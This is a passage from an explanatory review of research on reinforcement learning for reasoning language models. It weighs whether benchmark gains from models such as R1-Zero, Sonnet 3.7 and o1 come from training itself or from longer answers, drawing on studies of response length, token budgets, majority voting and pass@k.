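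The base model already reflected fairly often. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows, which simplifies to n(n + 1)/2. In another response, it wrote "Aha!" about a trigonometric identity.

This is compatible with DeepSeek's report that "wait" was nearly absent early in training. Liu and colleagues counted a question if any one of eight responses showed reflection, so their count could include even rare reflection. RL appears to have made an existing behavior much more common, and R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model.

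R1-Zero's responses were not reliably more accurate when they included reflection. For each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 new responses and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. This comparison may understate the value of reflection, because a model may be more likely to recheck its work when a solution is already going wrong. Reflection may also help during training by leading the model to try more approaches, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

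The prompt can make a base model look less capable than it is, and so make RL look more effective. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% with the prompt template that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 7.9%, 24.2% or 33.1%, depending on which of three prompts they used, and RL could raise it to around 40% with any of them. Much of the improvement from 7.9% therefore came from recovering ability that the template had suppressed. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers.

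RL also produced a large gain with responses limited to 3,000 tokens. The group's final recipe raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from 5 to 13 of the 30 problems.

### The Qwen2-Math-7B test

A base model might also have learned long reasoning by training on the output of a model that already reasoned at length. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned indirectly from answers generated by OpenAI models in its web data. To rule out exposure to reasoning models, they used Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1.

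After about 10,000 updates, the model scored well above Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, according to *DeepSeek-R1*:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after RL | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the competition took place after the base model's release, so its problems could not have been in the training text. The test shows that RL can produce a substantial gain without earlier exposure to o1's reasoning.

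This result is weaker evidence about why responses lengthen, because DeepSeek reports no response lengths for this model. DeepSeek also compares the model with a separately tuned one rather than with the same model before RL, so the gain from RL itself is unknown. The model's release before o1 rules out only training on text from reasoning models. Because it specialises in mathematics, it was probably trained on many human-written solutions in which the writer notices a mistake and starts again.

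### Rewarding longer responses

The most direct way to test whether length helps is to reward a model for writing longer responses. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, on questions about the relative positions of objects. They added 0.001 to the reward for every token, so an extra 1,000 tokens earned as much as a correct answer.

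Responses grew much longer, but accuracy barely changed. When the researchers asked where a giraffe stood relative to a person, the model said, among other things, that the giraffe was neither above nor below the person, and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

Without the length reward, the same model improved from 55.6% to 66.0% on CV-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, while its responses became shorter. They tended to give only a trivial, generic strategy before the answer. When asked which of two objects was closer to the camera, for example, the model wrote only that it would measure the distance to each. On these tasks, length and accuracy could each rise without the other.

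The base version of the model behaved more like R1-Zero. Its responses first became shorter, as it stopped producing stray web-page code, and then lengthened as accuracy rose from about 31% to 59%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning hinders real reasoning. But the instruction-tuned model finished with the higher score, so a good result here did not require longer responses. Spatial questions may also need much less written working than competition mathematics.

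A per-token reward is a crude test of whether length helps, because it rewards repetition as much as useful reasoning steps. Its failure shows that padding doesn't help, but leaves open whether a model benefits from extra tokens that it learns to produce because they lead to correct answers.

### Training models to reason more briefly

RL can also shorten long reasoning. GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all the sampled responses receive the same reward. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that this happened with more than half of the questions in two common training sets. To make use of these questions, they gave the relatively shorter responses a higher score when every response was correct. They report that this made reasoning more efficient without reducing overall performance.

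Another of their experiments gives a clearer picture, although they designed it to compare learning from correct and wrong answers. They trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned long reasoning from R1, with a length cap of 8,192 tokens. Then they tested each model on AIME 2024 under that cap and with up to 32,768 tokens:

| Model | Limit of 32,768 tokens, before → after RL | Limit of 8,192 tokens, before → after RL |
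|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 28.8% → 36.4% | 19.2% → 32.0% |
| Distilled 7B | 55.3% → 54.4% | 39.3% → 51.7% |

RL raised the 7B model's accuracy by 12 points under the tight token limit but not under the generous one, apparently because the model had learned to reach the same answers in fewer tokens. Here RL improved how the model used a fixed number of tokens, rather than raising accuracy by using more. But a distilled model starts RL with long and often wasteful responses, whereas R1-Zero started with short ones, so the two had different things to learn.

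### Is there a best length?

In the most systematic comparison, Nohara and colleagues trained each of three models many times, using the same data and number of steps but different length penalties. The resulting models differed mainly in response length.

One of their methods, the adaptive length penalty, subtracts β × length × success rate from the reward, where the success rate is the share of sampled responses to that question that are correct. If β is 0.00001, a 6,000-token response loses 0.045 when the model solves the question three times in four, but only 0.004 when it succeeds once in 16. The penalty therefore discourages long answers more strongly on easy questions than on hard ones.

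In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. That gap equals about one and a half of the 30 problems, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. But a similar pattern appeared with three kinds of penalty on a distilled 1.5B model, and in programming as well as mathematics. Doubling that model's token limit in the tests did not remove the decline, so cut-off responses did not cause it.

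On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy by contrast rose with response length, from 13.3% for the shortest responses to 21.5% for the longest. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 27.4% to 35.6%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that on such hard problems, even the models with the longest responses had not reached the length at which accuracy starts to fall. The best length thus depends on the problems, and a single length cap or penalty will suit some problems better than others.

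They also looked at why accuracy falls when responses get very long. If a model answers a problem 64 times and gets it right 26 times, with the other 38 answers scattered over many wrong numbers, its accuracy is 41% but its most common answer is correct. In most of their tests, the most common answer was correct more often as responses got longer, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. For the models with the longest responses, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but individual responses differed from it more often. Longer reasoning therefore helped more under majority voting than under pass@1, the measure that most studies of R1-Zero-like training report.

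## Do the gains come from training or from longer answers?

R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together, so its training curves can't show how much each contributed. Separating them takes four measurements: the model before and after RL, each with a short and a long token budget. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Short budget | Long budget |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 15% | 20% |
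| After RL | 30% | 75% |

Accuracy rises by 60 points, from 15 to 75, between the untrained model with a short budget and the trained model with a long one. If training is counted first, it accounts for 15 points (15 to 30) and length for 45 (30 to 75). If length is counted first, it accounts for 5 points (15 to 20) and training for 55 (20 to 75). Both calculations are correct. Training alone adds 15 points, length alone adds 5, and the other 40 appear only when the model has both, because RL makes the extra length useful.

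The equal-budget gain, which is the improvement from RL when the models before and after training have the same token limit, avoids this ambiguity. But it can differ between budgets. Here it is 15 points at the short budget and 55 at the long one. It can also shrink as the budget grows. The distilled 7B model that Mu and colleagues trained gained 12 points under a tight token limit and nothing under a generous one.

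### Ord's estimate of the equal-budget gain

Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) makes the fullest case that most of the improvement comes from longer answers. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at length, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5 (often called Sonnet 3.6), which does not. He assumes that Anthropic built the newer model by applying RL to the older one.

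He plots accuracy against the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale, using test results from the research group Epoch AI. Sonnet 3.7's results at different token counts lie close to a straight line, and the older model sits slightly below it. The vertical gap is his estimate of the gain at an equal token budget, and the rise in accuracy along the line to Sonnet 3.7's longest answers is the gain from length.

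| Test | Equal-budget gain, points | Gain from longer answers, points | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest grade | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the older model's.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested that training and longer answers each accounted for about half of the gains. They switched off Sonnet 3.7's thinking mode and attributed the improvement that remained to training. But even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of that improvement came from longer answers. Ord's trend line corrects for this difference in length.

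Ord counts training first. Of the four measurements, he lacks only the older model, Sonnet 3.6, with a long token budget. If extra tokens would have done little for that model, counting length first would credit nearly all of the improvement to training. Ord also writes that RL taught the model to use long chains productively. His main concern is cost, since a developer pays for training once but pays for tokens every time someone uses the model. His order makes sense for studying cost, because most of the improvement is available only to those who pay for the longer answers. But it doesn't show that the older model could have improved as much just by writing more.

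The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Sonnet 3.7's answers were never as short as the older model's, so Ord extends the line to lower token counts. The trend also can't stay straight near 0% or 100%, though he reports that S-shaped curves still give a much smaller gain from training than from length. If Anthropic also improved the model in ways other than RL, the equal-budget gain from RL would be even smaller.

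A test on an open model found a gain of similar size. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to follow a length given in the prompt, subtracting 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which a response missed its target. A further round of RL taught the model to treat the target as a maximum. This final version averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests with about 720 tokens per response, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 41.0% with about 750. The earlier version, which aimed for an exact length, scored only 41.2%. Both versions started from a model that had learned from R1's written reasoning, so even the five-point gain does not come from RL alone.

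Aggarwal and Welleck also tried forcing a reasoning model to stop when its token budget ran out. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 points lower than their models, because the cut-off often came mid-solution. The gain measured at equal, short budgets therefore depends heavily on whether the model was trained to be brief.

### What more RL would buy

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord examines the returns on further training using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL and from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute.

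The RL line is about half as steep, so an improvement that takes 100 (10²) times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 (10⁴) times as much RL compute. Ten times as much RL compute therefore improves results about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. Ord finds that pattern between o1 and o3, which used about ten times as much RL compute as o1.

OpenAI's original charts have no numbers on their compute axes. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) reproduces a later version with relative numbers, which confirm the factor of 100 but not the absolute amounts. Small errors in reading the charts matter because the scale is logarithmic. At 33 points per factor of 100, a 60-point improvement takes about 4,300 times more RL compute. A longer OpenAI curve, covering o1 and o3, rises from about 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000, which implies about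 7,400 times more compute for the same improvement. The estimate of 10,000 is therefore a reasonable rounding for these models on this test, but not a general law.

The RL chart also omits response lengths. If o1's answers grew during training, as R1-Zero's did, some of the improvement along the RL curve came from using more tokens. The gain from RL with the number of tokens held fixed would then be even smaller than Ord's figure suggests. Neither of his arguments relies on the training curves of R1 or DAPO, so the open replications don't confirm or refute his numbers.

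Ord attributed the success of RL so far to how little compute it used at first. If RL adds 1% to the compute used for a model's original training, ten times more RL adds only 10%, for a gain that would otherwise require three times as many tokens in every answer. But once RL uses as much compute as the original training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. A chart that the US company xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. Ord concluded that the period when RL could grow with little added compute was nearly over, and that further gains would depend mainly on longer answers.

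### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) challenged both the cost argument and the estimate of RL's returns. Epoch AI agrees that RL's gains come largely with longer chains of thought. It adds that RL also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute, and that such tasks often need more steps.

Its main point about cost is that a fixed level of ability quickly becomes cheaper to reach. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend more widely, with the price of a given benchmark score falling by a factor of about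 5 to 10 a year for frontier models.

These figures weaken the claim that long answers are a lasting drawback. They are weaker evidence about what RL contributes, because o4-mini and GPT-5.2 may differ in size and original training as well as in RL. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones. Still, the later model reached the same accuracy with about a ninth of the tokens, so the number of tokens needed for a given accuracy is not fixed.

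Epoch AI also objects that Ord's estimate of RL's returns is based on a few points from charts whose details OpenAI has not disclosed. Better algorithms could also change the slope. In one study, at a much smaller scale, accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with compute under a newer RL method as under GRPO. If OpenAI's RL curve became twice as steep, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, and scaling up RL compute would improve performance as much as scaling up inference compute by the same factor.

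Ord made a fairly moderate forecast the same day in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, expecting a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He was answering a reader's question, not Epoch AI's objections.

Token use can also rise because people give models larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the cost of a model's work with what a person would charge for the same task. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a person ten times as long, its relative cost has not changed. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but the data in its charts are invented to illustrate the idea. The distinction matters more for Ord's cost forecast than for his Sonnet comparison, where both models answered the same test questions.

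### DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-4o

DeepSeek has evidence against the idea that more tokens alone would be enough. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o more computation by taking a majority vote over 16 answers per problem. This used about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used, but barely improved GPT-4o's score. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to only 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer.

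GPT-4o and R1 have different base models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base as R1, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, 30 points above GPT-4o. Much of the 70-point gap between GPT-4o and R1 may therefore have nothing to do with training R1 to reason at length. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, which scored 77.9%, would be better controlled, but DeepSeek reports no response lengths for that comparison.

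GPT-4o also spent its extra tokens on separate attempts, whereas R1 spent them on one continuous chain of thought.

### One long chain or many short ones

In a single chain, the model can build on its earlier results and correct its mistakes. Separate attempts all start from the beginning, and majority voting combines only their final answers.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes 300 tokens to work out. A 3,000-token chain has room for all ten. Three separate 1,000-token attempts use the same number of tokens, but each completes only three steps, and running a hundred of them would get no further. Separate attempts work better when a problem depends on one idea that the model finds only occasionally. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 64 will succeed 96% of the time. The correct answer still has to be picked out from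 the rest, and majority voting will miss it if the wrong attempts tend to agree with one another.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some problems about whether points in a network are connected, one long chain of thought is worth exponentially many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests Google's Gemma 3 model on long sequences of simple steps, with and without a chain of thought. At equal token counts, majority voting over direct answers helped only slightly and fell well short of the chain of thought. The paper notes that other researchers have found voting much more competitive in mathematics.

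The two uses of computation can also complement each other. Majority voting raises R1's score on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%, and R1 solves 90.0% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts.

GPT-4o's poor results with voting therefore don't show how well it could have done with a single chain of 8,800 tokens. This is hard to test fairly, because a model that hasn't learned to reason at length may stop early or repeat itself. Ord's comparison doesn't measure the model before RL with a long token budget, and any attempt to do so would face the same problem.

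### Many attempts by the base model

To test whether RL creates new abilities, researchers usually give the base model many attempts instead of one long one. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, including DAPO's model and several from SimpleRL-Zoo. The RL-trained models did better with one try, but the models they had started from caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 tries.

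To see how this can happen, suppose that before RL, a model solves problem A in 20% of its tries and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 11% to 45%, but with 256 tries, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one solves only A. In a training run by Yue and colleagues, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They also found that the base model was already fairly likely to produce the RL-trained model's responses. They conclude that RL mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it solves.

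More recent evidence supports the same conclusion for easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved after RL but got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely next token. When the researchers let the original model vary its answers, it solved all 29 within 64 tries.

This result counts against the claim that these RL runs taught models to solve problems they could not solve before, but it is not evidence that RL merely adds inference compute. If the base model needs dozens of tries to find what the trained model finds in one, RL has saved a lot of computation. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct, even if the user could not have picked out the correct one.

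Lucky guesses might explain some of it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, with the reasoning judged by an 8B model trained on R1's outputs. On this measure, DAPO's 32B model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

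They also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time. If 30% of responses reason soundly, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.41. Under GRPO, sound responses then receive an average advantage of +1.00 and faulty ones −0.43, so training favours sound reasoning.

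Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and in five of the six clear cases they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also saw the same reversal in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. A judge that rejects sound but unfamiliar reasoning would also put the base model at a disadvantage.

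These training runs may also have been too short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would change the result. *ProRL* (2025), cited by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), argues that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this with a small model whose entire training they controlled. The model first learned to shorten strings of letters by applying simple rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for reducing a string to the right letter within 256 tokens. They made the harder problems too long to solve within that limit by applying one rule at a time. Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 test problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries each.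 After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries.

It did this by combining rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, so a shorter run would have missed most of them. The researchers got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

In the letter experiment, the token limit was the same before and after RL, and the model improved by shortening its working. But the limit was also what made the problems hard. With more tokens, the original model might have solved some of them by applying one rule at a time.
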